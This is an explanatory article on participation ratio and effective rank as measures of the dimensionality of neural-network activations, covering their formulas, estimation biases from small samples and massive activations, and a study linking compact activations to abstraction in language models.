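# Participation ratio and effective rank in neural networks, and whether low-dimensional activations aid generalisation

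## What participation ratio and effective rank measure

The participation ratio and the effective rank measure dimensionality, the number of directions over which a set of data points spreads. The result need not be a whole number. Neuroscientists compute the participation ratio on recordings from groups of neurons. Machine-learning researchers compute both measures on the internal values of artificial neural networks, where a single layer may hold thousands of numbers for each word of a text. Those numbers rarely vary independently, so the measured dimensionality is usually far lower than the size of the layer.

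It is not yet known whether a low count is good for a network. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) proposed that language models with low counts are better placed to infer the abstract rule behind an input, while models with high counts tend to follow the literal symbols.

### From activations to a spectrum

When a language model processes a hundred texts, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token (a word or a piece of a word), with one number per unit. Stacking one layer's lists as rows gives an activation matrix, with N rows for the tokens and d columns for the units. Each row is a point in d-dimensional space, so the matrix represents a cloud of N points. Subtracting each column's mean centres the cloud on the origin.

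The covariance matrix is a d-by-d table that summarises the shape of this cloud. Its diagonal holds each unit's variance, the average squared distance of that unit's values from their mean. Each off-diagonal entry is the average product of two units' centred values. It is positive when the two units rise and fall together, negative when one rises as the other falls, and near zero when neither pattern holds.

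The first principal direction of the cloud is the one along which the points have the largest variance. The second is the direction of largest variance at right angles to the first, the third is the direction of largest variance at right angles to both, and so on until no directions remain. Finding these directions is called principal component analysis, or PCA. They are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which means that multiplying the matrix by one of them stretches it without turning it. The stretching factor is the eigenvalue, and it equals the variance of the cloud along that direction. The full list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest, λ₁, λ₂, …, is called the spectrum. Its sum is the total variance of all the units.

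An example with two units shows why it is useful to have a soft count of dimensions, one that need not be a whole number. Suppose each unit has a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.9. The covariance matrix then has eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1, so 95% of the variance lies along the diagonal. The ordinary rank of the matrix, which is the number of eigenvalues above zero, is still 2, but a sensible count would be a little more than 1. The participation ratio is 1.10 and the effective rank is 1.22.

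The spectrum doesn't show which units vary. There is one nonzero eigenvalue whether a single unit in a thousand varies while the rest stay fixed, or all thousand rise and fall in lockstep. So "diffuse" is a safer word than "distributed" for activations that spread over many directions. In its older meaning, a distributed representation is one in which many units share in coding each item, and the thousand units in lockstep fit that description even though they vary along a single direction.

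### Two soft counts

The participation ratio (PR) is the square of the summed eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

For the effective rank (ER), first divide each eigenvalue by the total, so that pᵢ = λᵢ / Σ λⱼ is the share of the variance along direction i. The shares add up to 1, like probabilities, and so they have a Shannon entropy, the standard measure of how evenly a set of probabilities spreads. ER is the exponential of that entropy:

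ER = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Suppose n eigenvalues all equal c and the rest are zero. Then PR is (nc)² divided by nc², which is n. Each nonzero share is 1/n, so the entropy is ln n and ER is also n. Both measures therefore count the nonzero eigenvalues when these are all equal. For any other spectrum, each measure gives an equivalent number of equal eigenvalues. Del Giudice (2020), in a tutorial with examples from personality psychology, describes effective dimensionality as the number of perpendicular dimensions with equal variance that would replace the actual structure of the variables.

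PR is also 1 divided by the probability of picking the same direction twice in two independent random picks, where each direction's chance of being picked is its share of the variance. That probability is Σ pᵢ². The exponential of an entropy can give an "effective number" of anything, not just directions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 750 metaphors for time collected from 15 language models. The metaphors compared time to 37 different things, but four in five used a river, and the effective number of comparisons was 6.23.

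The name "participation ratio" comes from solid-state physics. A vibration may involve every atom in a sample or only a few, and the ratio, applied to the atoms' squared amplitudes, measures how many take part. Balduzzi (2026), in *Differential Functionalism*, traces the ratio to Bell and Dean (1970), who computed the vibrations of glass in *Atomic vibrations in vitreous silica* and found them less spread out in space than those of a perfect crystal, and most localised at high frequencies and near band edges. Neuroscientists apply the ratio to principal directions instead of atoms. Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, and Litwin-Kumar and colleagues (2017) were among those who adopted it as a measure of the dimension of neural activity.

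PR never exceeds ER, and ER never exceeds the rank. Both bounds hold because the log of a weighted average is at least as large as the weighted average of the logs. With the shares pᵢ as both the weights and the values being averaged, this gives ln Σ pᵢ² ≥ Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Negating both sides reverses the inequality, and taking exponentials then gives PR ≤ ER. Averaging 1/pᵢ over the nonzero shares with the same weights shows that the entropy is at most the log of the rank, so ER is at most the rank.

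The measures in this ordering are all exponentials of the Rényi entropy, ln(Σ pᵢ^α) / (1 − α), at different orders α. Order 2 gives PR, the limit as α approaches 1 gives ER, and order 0 gives the rank. As the order rises, small shares matter less and the count falls or stays the same. Ecologists use the same family to measure diversity, with shares of species in place of shares of directions in the spectrum.

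Neither PR nor ER depends on the size of the cloud of activations. Multiplying every activation by ten makes all the eigenvalues a hundred times larger but leaves their shares of the total unchanged. (Multiplying only some of the units by ten does change the shares, and so both counts.) So activations with a low PR or ER need not be tightly bunched, and tightly bunched activations can have a high PR or ER. Schaeffer and colleagues found an example of the latter when they used an embedding model to convert metaphors on twelve topics into lists of numbers. Within each model, the responses about time were the most tightly bunched. Yet when the topics were ranked from least to most diverse, time came eleventh by ER and twelfth by PR. Most responses were close to the river metaphor, and the small variation around it was spread across many directions.

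### A short spectrum and a long tail

For the spectrum (4, 2, 1, 1), the eigenvalues sum to 8 and their squares sum to 22, so PR is 64/22, or 2.91. The shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which give an entropy of 1.75 times ln 2 and an ER of 2 to the power 1.75, or 3.36. The rank is 4. The three values are close enough to lead to the same conclusions.

If one eigenvalue is 100 and a hundred others are each 1, the total is 200, so the large direction holds half the variance and each small one holds half a percent. PR is 40,000/10,100, or 3.96, while ER is 20 and the rank is 101.

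PR is about 4 and effective rank about 20 because the two formulas weight small shares differently. PR squares each share, so 0.005 becomes 0.000025. A hundred of those add up to 0.0025, compared with 0.25 for the large direction, so the tail holds half of the variance but contributes only 1% of the sum that determines PR. Effective rank uses entropy, which multiplies each small share by ln 200, or about 5.3, so the tail contributes 88% of the entropy.

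The largest direction's share of the variance limits PR but not ER. If that share is s, PR cannot exceed 1/s², however many other directions there are, so a direction with half the variance limits PR to 4. If the other half is spread evenly over m directions, ER is 2√m, which reaches 200 when m is 10,000. In a network where a few units take very large values, PR may mostly describe those units.

The two measures can therefore rank a pair of networks in opposite orders. A layer with ten equal eigenvalues has a PR and an ER of 10, so its spectrum is more diffuse than the long-tailed one by PR (10 against 4) but more compact by ER (10 against 20). PR is the more useful measure if the hundred small directions are noise, but it misses most of the information in them if later layers use it. The spectrum doesn't show which is true, because it measures how much the activations vary along each direction,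 not whether the network uses that variation.

Both measures are less sensitive than the rank to very small eigenvalues. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a spectrum of D equal eigenvalues, where adding one tiny eigenvalue raises the rank to D + 1 but barely changes PR. With three eigenvalues of 1 and one of 0.01, the rank is 4, PR is 3.02 and ER is 3.06. Real activations nearly always have some noise in every direction, so their rank is not very informative.

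An older alternative is to count the principal directions needed to reach some fixed percentage of the variance. This count depends heavily on the percentage chosen. In the long-tailed spectrum, one direction is enough for 50%, but 90% takes 81. Chun and colleagues also repeat a rule of thumb from Gao and colleagues that if PR is about n, the n largest eigenvalues typically explain 70 to 80% of the variance. The top three hold 87.5% for (4, 2, 1, 1), and the top four hold only 51.5% for the long tail, so the rule describes typical spectra and is unreliable for an unfamiliar one.

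PR can also be computed without finding the eigenvalues, because their sum equals the sum of the covariance matrix's diagonal, and the sum of their squares equals the sum of all the matrix's squared entries. For the two units with covariance 0.9, PR is 2² divided by (1 + 1 + 0.81 + 0.81), which again gives 1.10. If the variances of the units are fixed, any correlation between them lowers PR because it adds to the denominator.

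### The same names for different numbers

The name "effective rank" is older than its use on network activations. Roy and Vetterli proposed it in *The Effective Rank* (2007) for signal processing, where engineers often want to adjust parameters until a matrix loses rank. Gradient methods cannot minimise rank because it takes only whole-number values, so Roy and Vetterli wanted a substitute that varies smoothly. Their definition is the exponential of a Shannon entropy, as above, but the shares are the matrix's singular values, each divided by their sum.

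Singular values are the stretching factors of any matrix, square or not. For a covariance matrix they equal the eigenvalues, so Roy and Vetterli's number is exactly ER. For the centred activation matrix, each singular value is proportional to the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, and taking square roots flattens the spectrum. For example, eigenvalues of 4, 2, 1 and 1 become singular values in the proportions 2, 1.41, 1 and 1, and the effective rank rises from 3.36 to 3.83. RankMe, a score for judging pretrained networks without labelled data, also normalises singular values.

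Roy and Vetterli also gave a reason for taking the exponential of an entropy, adapting a result that L. L. Campbell published in 1960. They considered R independent random vectors, each with M components and the same covariance matrix, and all the products that take one component from each vector. Describing these products exactly takes M to the power R coefficients, but about ER to the power R of them are enough for the error to approach zero as R grows. So, on average, ER of the M coefficients per vector are significant.

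PR also has a singular-value version. Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, apply the PR formula to singular values when they analyse a regression matrix, and in one passage use "effective rank" for a quantity they plot as participation ratio. Balduzzi defines "effective rank" by the PR formula, with squared singular values in place of eigenvalues, and applies it to a matrix of sensitivities of a system's outputs to its inputs. The table gives all the variants for the two spectra, with the singular values taken from the activation matrix.

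| Measure | Eigenvalues 4, 2, 1, 1 | One eigenvalue of 100, a hundred of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PR | 2.91 | 3.96 |
| ER | 3.36 | 20.0 |
| PR formula on singular values | 3.66 | 60.5 |
| ER formula on singular values (Roy and Vetterli) | 3.83 | 89.2 |
| Rank | 4 | 101 |

So two papers could report an "effective rank" of 4 and of 89 for the same layer on the same inputs, both following a published definition. From here on, PR and ER are computed from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix unless otherwise stated.

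Some authors also divide by the number of eigenvalues. Chakraborty and colleagues do this for both measures. With N tokens and d units they set K to whichever of the two is smaller, and report PR/K and ER/K, which run from 1/K to 1. A normalised value is a fraction of the available directions. That makes networks of different widths look comparable, but it changes the question. Given plenty of tokens, a PR of 40 is 0.04 in a layer of 1,000 units and 0.01 in a layer of 4,000. The wider layer appears four times as compact though its activations spread over the same number of directions. With fewer tokens than units, K is the number of tokens, and the normalised value depends on how much text the researcher used. (The unnormalised counts shift with the amount of data too, for a different reason: a small sample biases them.)

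### Flat directions and curved sets

PR, ER and the variance cutoff all count linear directions, so they measure linear dimensionality, which Chun and colleagues call global dimensionality. This can differ greatly from the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the set.

PR and ER can be much larger than the intrinsic dimension of the activations. In an artificial example, an angle θ runs once round the circle, and a hundred units respond with cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, and so on up to cos 50θ and sin 50θ. θ alone determines every unit's activation, so the activations form a closed curve with an intrinsic dimension of 1. But each unit has a variance of 1/2 and no two units are correlated, so the spectrum is a hundred equal eigenvalues, and PR and ER are both 100.

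Intrinsic dimension can also exceed PR. A Gaussian cloud with the long-tailed spectrum above varies in all 101 directions, though only slightly in most of them, so its intrinsic dimension is 101 while its PR is 4.

Methods for estimating intrinsic dimension use small neighbourhoods, where a smooth curved set is nearly flat. TwoNN, a common method, compares the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The higher the dimension of the set, the closer to equal these two distances tend to be. The method is sensitive to noise because it works at the smallest scale in the data.

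For a less artificial example from brain recordings, Gao and colleagues considered a monkey reaching for one of eight targets arranged around it. Any moment of the average reach can be described by two numbers, the time since it began and the angle of the target, so the recorded activity lies on a curved surface with an intrinsic dimension of 2. The linear dimensionality is the number of flat directions this surface spans, and it is limited by how quickly activity can change. For a reach at a single angle, activity needs some minimum time τ to change appreciably, so in a reach of duration T (about 600 milliseconds in their example) the number of directions is at most proportional to T/τ. A similar argument limits how many turns activity can make as the angle varies. Gao and colleagues used such quantities to prove a bound on linear dimensionality, and concluded that recordings from animals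 are low-dimensional in large part because the tasks are simple. Recording more neurons during the same task would not raise the linear dimensionality. In artificial networks, PR and ER likewise describe a network together with the inputs chosen for it, and a narrow set of inputs can produce compact activations in a network that is capable of much more.

An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, illustrates linear and intrinsic dimension with a printed page folded into a paper crane. PCA would find the crane's three-dimensional shape, which one needs to see that its wings are on opposite sides of its body, but reading the article requires unfolding the sheet into two dimensions. Linear dimension is particularly relevant to neural networks because a unit in a later layer begins by taking a weighted sum of the values before it, and the number of linear dimensions limits how many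 independent weighted sums there are. A study that finds a low intrinsic dimension has not shown that PR is low, or vice versa.

### The claim under test

Chakraborty and colleagues propose that models with compact activations infer the abstract rule behind an input and apply it to new cases, while models with diffuse activations follow the input's surface form, that is, its literal symbols and their frequencies.

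Their example is a sequence such as ABAB. A model that follows the surface form repeats the last symbol, B, or copies part of what it has seen, while a model that has inferred the alternation continues with A. They hypothesise that diffuse models "may overfit the surface form" and describe the relationships in their data from eight language models as associational.

The proposal combines several claims that could be true or false separately. One is that compactness correlates with generalisation, meaning good performance on inputs that were not in the training data. A model can perform well on new inputs without using an abstract rule if those inputs resemble the training data closely enough on the surface, so a correlation between PR and test accuracy does not establish the mechanism.

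A stronger claim is that compactness goes with abstraction. Abstraction here means that the network represents a rule or a variable in a way that still works when the surface form changes, for example when the alternating letters become alternating brackets. Testing this claim requires inputs that separate the rule from the surface form, or an examination of how the network encodes the rule. The overall count of directions may reveal little about abstraction, because a rule such as "the symbols alternate" might occupy one direction out of thousands, and the network could represent it equally well whether the rest of its activity was compact or diffuse.

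The causal claim is that compact activations produce generalisation or abstraction. But greater model size, or longer training on better data, might produce both more compact activations and better performance. In that case, forcing a poor model's activations into fewer directions would not help it, or would harm it. Only an experiment that changes dimensionality while holding the rest of training fixed tests the causal claim directly.

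The proposal is about differences between finished models. A researcher could also ask whether the more compact layers of one model are the more abstract ones, whether a model does better on the inputs it represents compactly, or whether generalisation improves during training as PR falls. The answer to any one of these questions could be yes while the answers to the others are no.

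## Estimating the two measures from a model's activations

Every version of the proposal compares PR or ER between models, layers or stages of training. A researcher makes several choices before applying the formulas, and a single choice can change the ER of the same layer on the same texts by a factor of almost 300.

### From texts to a spectrum

Measuring PR or ER at one layer of a language model takes seven steps:

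1. Choose a set of texts and run the model on them.
2. Choose a layer and record its values for every token.
3. Decide which tokens become rows of the activation matrix.
4. Rescale the rows or columns, or leave them as they are.
5. Subtract each column's mean.
6. Compute the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix.
7. Apply the formula for PR or ER.

As in the recordings of reaching monkeys, narrow inputs give low counts, so the choice of texts in step 1 already limits the result.

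Most language models are transformers, in which each layer computes an update for every token and adds it to that token's list of numbers. Researchers usually record this running total, called the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, a very large value from an early layer remains in every later recording until another layer cancels it. Transformers also rescale each token's list to a standard overall magnitude before computing an update, so recordings taken just before and just after rescaling can have very different spectra.

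The rows are usually either all the tokens of all the texts, pooled together, or only the last token of each text. In a model that processes text from left to right, only the last token's activations can depend on the whole text. With 100 texts of 200 tokens, pooling gives 20,000 rows and keeping the last token gives 100. Pooling also captures variation between words in the same text, which keeping only the last token leaves out. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) instead computes ER from the covariances between token positions rather than units, so its ER counts patterns across the positions of a text.

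Dividing each row by its length gives every token equal weight. Dividing each column by its standard deviation does the same for units, but removes the differences between their variances. Wang (2026) treated those differences as part of the signal in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* and therefore rescaled only the rows.

Without the centring in step 5, the spectrum also reflects the distance of the mean activation from the origin. Suppose the activations vary evenly over 100 directions with a variance of 1 in each, so PR is 100, and their mean lies at a distance of 10 from the origin in another direction. The uncentred spectrum then has one eigenvalue of 100 and 100 eigenvalues of 1, and PR falls to about 4. Schaeffer and colleagues found a dominant mean direction of this kind in their embeddings of model responses. When they skipped the centring, rewording the prompts still raised PR and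 ER, but all the values were smaller.

Centring can reverse the direction of a change in effective rank. Wang trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from Alibaba, at a deliberately high learning rate, one too high for normal training, and tracked the effective rank computed from singular values. The centred version fell in all three training runs, while the uncentred version rose in two.

It also matters that the researcher centres columns rather than rows, because the two generally give different PRs. Subtracting each column's mean leaves the variation from input to input, and Chun and colleagues call the resulting PR the task dimensionality. Subtracting each row's mean leaves the variation from unit to unit, and they call that PR the neuron dimensionality.

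Some researchers divide the covariance by N, the number of rows, and others by N − 1, but the choice changes neither measure because constant factors cancel. When there are fewer rows than units, it is quicker to compute the eigenvalues from the N-by-N matrix of dot products between the centred rows. Its nonzero eigenvalues are the same as those of the covariance matrix up to a constant factor.

### Why small samples give low counts

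A centred cloud of N points spans at most N − 1 directions, so a PR or ER estimated from 100 inputs can't exceed 99. The estimates are biased even well below that limit, and the table of dot products shows why.

For simplicity, suppose that every row has length 1 and that the true mean is zero. The N diagonal entries of the table, where each input pairs with itself, are all 1, so the eigenvalues sum to N. Their squares sum to the total of all the squared entries in the table. The diagonal contributes N to that total. Each of the N(N − 1) other entries contributes the squared dot product of two different inputs, which on average equals 1 divided by the true PR. Dividing the total by N² gives

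1/PR (measured) ≈ 1/N + 1/PR (true)

where the 1/N comes entirely from the diagonal. An input always resembles itself perfectly, and in a small sample these self-pairs make up a large part of the table, so the inputs look more alike than they are.

Chun and colleagues derived the general rule for a study that samples both inputs and units:

1/PR (measured) ≈ 1/inputs + 1/units + 1/PR (true)

The reciprocals add, so the smallest of the three numbers has the most influence on the result. Strictly, the left-hand side is the average of 1/PR over many samples. The rule assumes that the inputs and units are independent random draws from much larger populations, that all rows have about the same length, that all columns do too, and that all three numbers on the right are large.

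With 100 inputs, 4,096 units and a true PR of 100, the right-hand side is 0.01 + 0.00024 + 0.01 = 0.02024, so the measured PR is about 49. It would be about 89 with 1,000 inputs and 97 with 10,000.

The units term matters mostly in neuroscience, where electrodes may pick up a few hundred neurons out of millions. A researcher who records a language model's layer has all its units, so the term drops out when estimating that layer's PR. In the example, dropping it only changes 49 to 50, because almost all the bias comes from having too few inputs.

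The bias is also larger when the true PR is higher. With 100 inputs and 4,096 units, a true PR of 50 is measured as 33 and a true PR of 500 as 82, so a tenfold difference between two models shrinks to a factor of 2.5. The models are still ranked correctly in this case, but the order can reverse if the samples differ in size. For example, a true PR of 100 is measured as 89 on 1,000 inputs, while a true PR of 200 is measured as 66 on 100 inputs.

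The number of inputs needed therefore depends on the quantity the researcher is measuring. Few are needed if the spectrum is steep. In *A scale-dependent measure of system dimensionality* (2020), Recanatesi, Bradde and colleagues considered power-law spectra, in which the k-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/k^α. If α is greater than 1, PR approaches a fixed value as the number of directions grows. For α = 2 that value is 2.5, and a few hundred inputs would be plenty even in a layer with thousands of units.

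Two of the assumptions are doubtful for pooled tokens. Neighbouring tokens share a topic and much of their context, so they are not independent, and 20,000 tokens from 100 texts carry less information than 20,000 tokens from 20,000 separate texts. The rows may also differ in length. For that case, Chun and colleagues replace the number of inputs in the rule with an effective number, (Σ mᵢ)² / Σ mᵢ², where mᵢ is the squared length of row i. This is itself a participation ratio, applied to rows instead of directions. If one row out of a thousand accounts for nearly all of the total squared length, the effective number of inputs is close to 1.

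### Leaving out the self-pairs

Chun and colleagues remove most of the bias by leaving out the terms that cause it. The numerator and denominator of the PR formula are both averages of products of four activations. Ignoring centring, each product in the numerator is the square of one activation times the square of another, and each product in the denominator multiplies together the four activations of two units on two inputs. The usual calculation averages over every combination, including those that repeat an input or a unit. The corrected estimator averages only over combinations in which all the inputs are different and all the units are different. Because these inputs and units are drawn independently, both averages are unbiased at any sample size.

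Centring adds products that involve three or four different inputs, so the estimator needs at least four rows. A researcher who has recorded every unit can apply the correction to the rows alone. The amount of computation grows with the size of the matrix at the same rate as for the ordinary PR.

A small bias remains because PR is a ratio, and the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not generally unbiased. Suppose the numerator is always 2 and the denominator is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The average numerator divided by the average denominator is 1, but the average of the two ratios, 2 and 0.67, is 1.33. Chun and colleagues calculated that the remaining bias shrinks proportionally as the numbers of inputs and units grow. Its main term disappears in some symmetrical cases, such as when inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere and their similarity depends only on the angle between them.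 The correction usually removes a much larger bias, which grows roughly with the square of the true PR.

They first tested the estimator on artificial data with a true PR of 50 and some added noise. They varied the number of inputs while keeping 100 units, and the number of units while keeping 200 inputs. Their estimates stayed close to 50 except in very small samples. By the rule above, the ordinary PR would be about 29 with 200 inputs and 100 units, even without noise.

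The test on a language model used Llama 3, an open model from Meta, and a translation dataset with 483 sentences in each language. PR was computed separately for each of nine languages, from the activations of each sentence's last token in a layer of 4,096 units, and then averaged. As expected for a network with no missing units, correcting for the sampling of units made almost no difference, and correcting for the sampling of sentences alone did as well as correcting for both. With only a tenth of the sentences, or about 48 per language, the ordinary PR was far too low at every layer. It still rose and fell with depth broadly as it should, but it did not show the finer differences between layers.

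In this test, the corrected estimate for Llama 3 is stable as the sample shrinks. Chun and colleagues found similar stability in recordings from mouse, monkey and human visual areas. The test doesn't show that the estimate is accurate, because the true PR of Llama 3 is unknown, so the evidence of accuracy comes from the artificial data.

The correction does not carry over to ER. It relies on the numerator and denominator of PR being sums of products of activations, and the logarithm in the entropy cannot be written that way. The size of the bias also differs. For Gaussian activations that spread evenly over 100 directions, 100 inputs give a PR of about 50 and an ER of about 61, so ER is slightly less biased. With the long-tailed spectrum of one eigenvalue of 100 and a hundred of 1, 100 inputs leave PR at about 3.9 but lower ER from 20 to about 16. A researcher who prefers ER can compute it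 on larger and larger samples and check that it levels off.

### One token can outweigh all the others

More data does not improve the estimates if a few rows of the activation matrix are extremely large, as some are in most language models. The middle layers usually contain massive activations, which are values thousands of times larger than normal in a few units, typically on the first token of the text. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved that a single token with large enough activations makes the whole matrix almost one-dimensional.

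Their theorem concerns the uncentred matrix for a single text. Let M be the squared length of the first token's row and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the other rows, so that the eigenvalues sum to M + R. The largest eigenvalue is the most that any single direction can capture, so it is at least as much as the first token's own direction captures. That direction captures all of M, plus some fraction α of R that depends on how closely the other tokens line up with the first. Hence

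λ₁ ≥ M + αR

Dividing by the total gives a lower bound of (c + α)/(c + 1) on the largest direction's share, where c = M/R. The bound is lowest, at c/(c + 1), when the other tokens are all at right angles to the first, so that α = 0.

With c = 100, the share is at least 100/101, or 99%. PR cannot exceed 1 divided by the square of that share, which is 1.02. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also derived a bound on the entropy, which limits ER to 1.13 for a matrix of rank 1,000. These limits hold however the other tokens are arranged, so PR would be between 1 and 1.02 whether those tokens spread evenly over hundreds of directions or lay along one line.

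The ratio c compares one token with all the others combined, so c reaches 100 only when that token's row is very long. In a text of 1,000 tokens where the other rows all have length 1, the first token's row would need a length of about 316 for c to reach 100. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues observed first tokens growing by factors of 1,000 to 10,000.

Centring hardly helps. If the other tokens average to zero, the mean of a T-token text is the first token's row divided by T, and subtracting it removes only 1/T of M. With 100 tokens and c = 100, the largest share is still 99% and PR is still at most 1.02. Pooling many texts doesn't dilute the effect either, provided that their first tokens all point the same way. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found this in Qwen3-4B, where the first token's activations, after becoming massive, stayed nearly the same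 across inputs and across most later layers.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested how much of the low dimensionality in real models comes from this one token. They ran six models on 7,500 school mathematics problems and tracked the entropy of the uncentred spectrum (the logarithm of its ER) from layer to layer. When the first token's activation vector became much longer, entropy dropped in the same layer, and the two changes had an average correlation of −0.9. In the middle layers of the smallest model, Pythia 410M, the measured entropy was almost as high as theoretically possible with a first-token vector of that length, so the first token accounted for nearly all of the compression in those layers.

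They then removed the massive activation from Llama 3 8B, where it comes from the first layer's feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. They deleted only the block's contribution to the first token. The first token's activation vector, normally about a hundred times as long as the others, stayed at most twice as long, and entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

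Those figures are hard to convert into a number of directions because the text gives them in bits, while entropy plots elsewhere in the paper are labelled "normalized". If the figures are in bits, ER rose from 1.01 to at most 1.41, which is still very low. If they are fractions of the maximum entropy, ER rose from 1.15 to as much as 32 for a matrix of rank 1,000. In either case, the intact model's ER was close to 1 because of one token.

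Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B need more than one such deletion because they build up their massive activations in stages. Entropy recovered fully only when Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues blocked every stage. In Gemma 7B, all tokens start with large norms, and the early layers create the same imbalance by shrinking every token except the first. A model may also have several massive tokens. The theorem does not cover this case, but ER would then be limited to roughly the number of such tokens.

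### Whether the model needs its outliers

Work from 2026 suggests that massive activations carry very little information about a model's input, although a model trained with them comes to depend on them. A PR near 1 that results from massive activations therefore probably reveals little about how the model represents its input.

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced the extreme values through the residual stream. One or two early blocks add them, the middle blocks leave them almost unchanged, and one or more late blocks cancel them by adding values of the same size and opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks, two per layer, block 14 adds the extreme values and blocks 70 and 72 cancel them. The low PR of the layers in between therefore results from a few additions and subtractions, regardless of the other tokens' activations in those layers.

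The first token's state is almost the same for every input, so it works more like a constant than a representation. Sun and colleagues describe it as an implicit parameter of the model. They found that changing how a network normalises its activations can suppress massive activations without making it worse at language modelling. The networks kept their attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the model's attention regardless of their meaning and often also have massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports the same outcome from weakening the training signal along one of the paths inside the attention mechanism. Shi and colleagues instead partly masked the dominant units in the input to the attention mechanism. This slightly improved a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, for example from 53.8% to 54.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

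Deleting the outliers from a trained network, however, can reduce its accuracy. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) set the four largest activations to zero in a small text model trained on Shakespeare, and its accuracy fell from 63% to 26%. Zeroing four random activations had no such effect. They also found massive activations in non-transformer image classifiers, where the outliers appeared alongside resistance to small input changes designed to mislead the classifiers.

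These results are compatible, because a network can come to rely on a constant that a differently built network would not need. But they create a problem for comparing models by PR. Two models could predict text equally well and represent ordinary words in equally many directions, yet have very different PRs in their middle layers because they normalise differently.

Wang's measurements of Qwen3-0.6B show how large the distortion can be. The model has 1,024 units per layer and the sample contained about 31,000 tokens, so a shortage of data did not cause the distortion. In the table, "rescaled" means that Wang divided each token's row by its length before computing the spectrum. All the values come from centred data.

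| Layer | Rows | Largest direction's share | ER | ER formula on singular values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 of 28 | as recorded | 99.5% | 1.06 | 121 |
| 14 of 28 | rescaled | 5.8% | 309 | 782 |
| Last | as recorded | 13.4% | 193 | 823 |
| Last | rescaled | 13.1% | 192 | 818 |

Before rescaling, the middle layer appears to use a single direction and the last layer almost 200. After rescaling, the middle layer has the higher ER, and even the version based on singular values rises more than sixfold there. The last layer barely changes, because Wang recorded it after the model's final normalisation.

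Each remedy for massive activations has a drawback. Rescaling the rows discards any real differences in length between ordinary tokens. Dropping the first token is simpler, but massive activations sometimes also occur on full stops or line breaks. Limiting the most variable units, as Chakraborty and colleagues did in a robustness check, keeps all the tokens but requires choosing how many units to limit and how strictly. If PR or ER stays about the same under two of these treatments, massive activations are probably not responsible for its value.

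### Valleys and peaks across depth

The choice of tokens can reverse the shape of a plot of dimensionality against depth. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used all the tokens of a text, including the first, and found that entropy fell sharply within the first fifth of the network, stayed low until about 85% of the way through, and then recovered as the other tokens grew to a length similar to the first token's. They saw this pattern in models including Llama 3 8B. Chun and colleagues used only the last token of each sentence and found that PR rose towards the middle layers of Llama 3 and then fell.

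Massive activations explain much of the disagreement. A matrix of last tokens normally contains no first tokens, so the huge row that creates the valley is missing. Chun and colleagues also centred the data, used PR instead of entropy, and measured variation between sentences instead of within a text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of token choice. Still, rescaling the tokens alone changed Wang's middle layer from far more compact than the last layer to more diffuse. Both groups cite Skean and colleagues' *Layer by Layer* (2025) as having found the same profile as their own, even though the two profiles are opposite.

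ER shows the same rise and collapse in Evo, a model of DNA sequences. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) found that ER peaks at layers 9 and 10, then drops at layer 11, where the length of the first token's activation vector increases sharply.

Token position matters beyond the first token, because an outlier unit that distorts PR for a layer as a whole may not distort it at a particular token. In Llama 3.1, a single unit holds 32% of the variance of the residual stream. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) tested whether this unit also dominates at the token used to study the model's refusals and judgements. PR there rose only modestly, from 10.2 on the raw activations to 14.2 after scaling every unit to the same variance, so the outlier was not determining the result.

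A depth profile also depends on whether ER is computed from singular values or eigenvalues. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) computed ER from singular values in 21 models and found that in transformers, ER at the output layer was still 87% of its peak. That figure cannot be compared with a profile based on eigenvalues.

A mid-layer dip in dimensionality across pooled tokens is weak evidence that a model is condensing its input into a few abstract features, because a single token with nearly constant activations can produce it. To study what the middle layers encode about meaning, a researcher has to look at the other tokens' activations.

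### What a study needs to report

For another researcher to compare a PR or ER with their own, a study should give:

- the source, number and length of the texts, and the number of rows in the activation matrix
- the layer, and whether the recording comes before or after normalisation
- which tokens became rows, and whether they include the first token of each text
- any centring or rescaling, and whether it applied to rows or columns
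- the exact formula, including whether it uses eigenvalues or singular values, with the unnormalised value alongside any normalised one
- the largest direction's share of the variance
- a correction for sample size, or the values for several sample sizes

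## The eight-model study that links compact activations to abstraction

The direct evidence that compact models abstract and diffuse models follow the surface form comes from eight open language models, tested mainly on continuing sequences of symbols. Chakraborty and colleagues had a broader aim, which was to compare models by their internal values as well as their test scores, because leaderboard scores can rise when test questions leak into training data or when developers tune a model to a particular test. Their method, Latent Performance Profiling, gives each model three numbers: PR, ER and an "uncertainty floor", the lowest average entropy of its next-token predictions.

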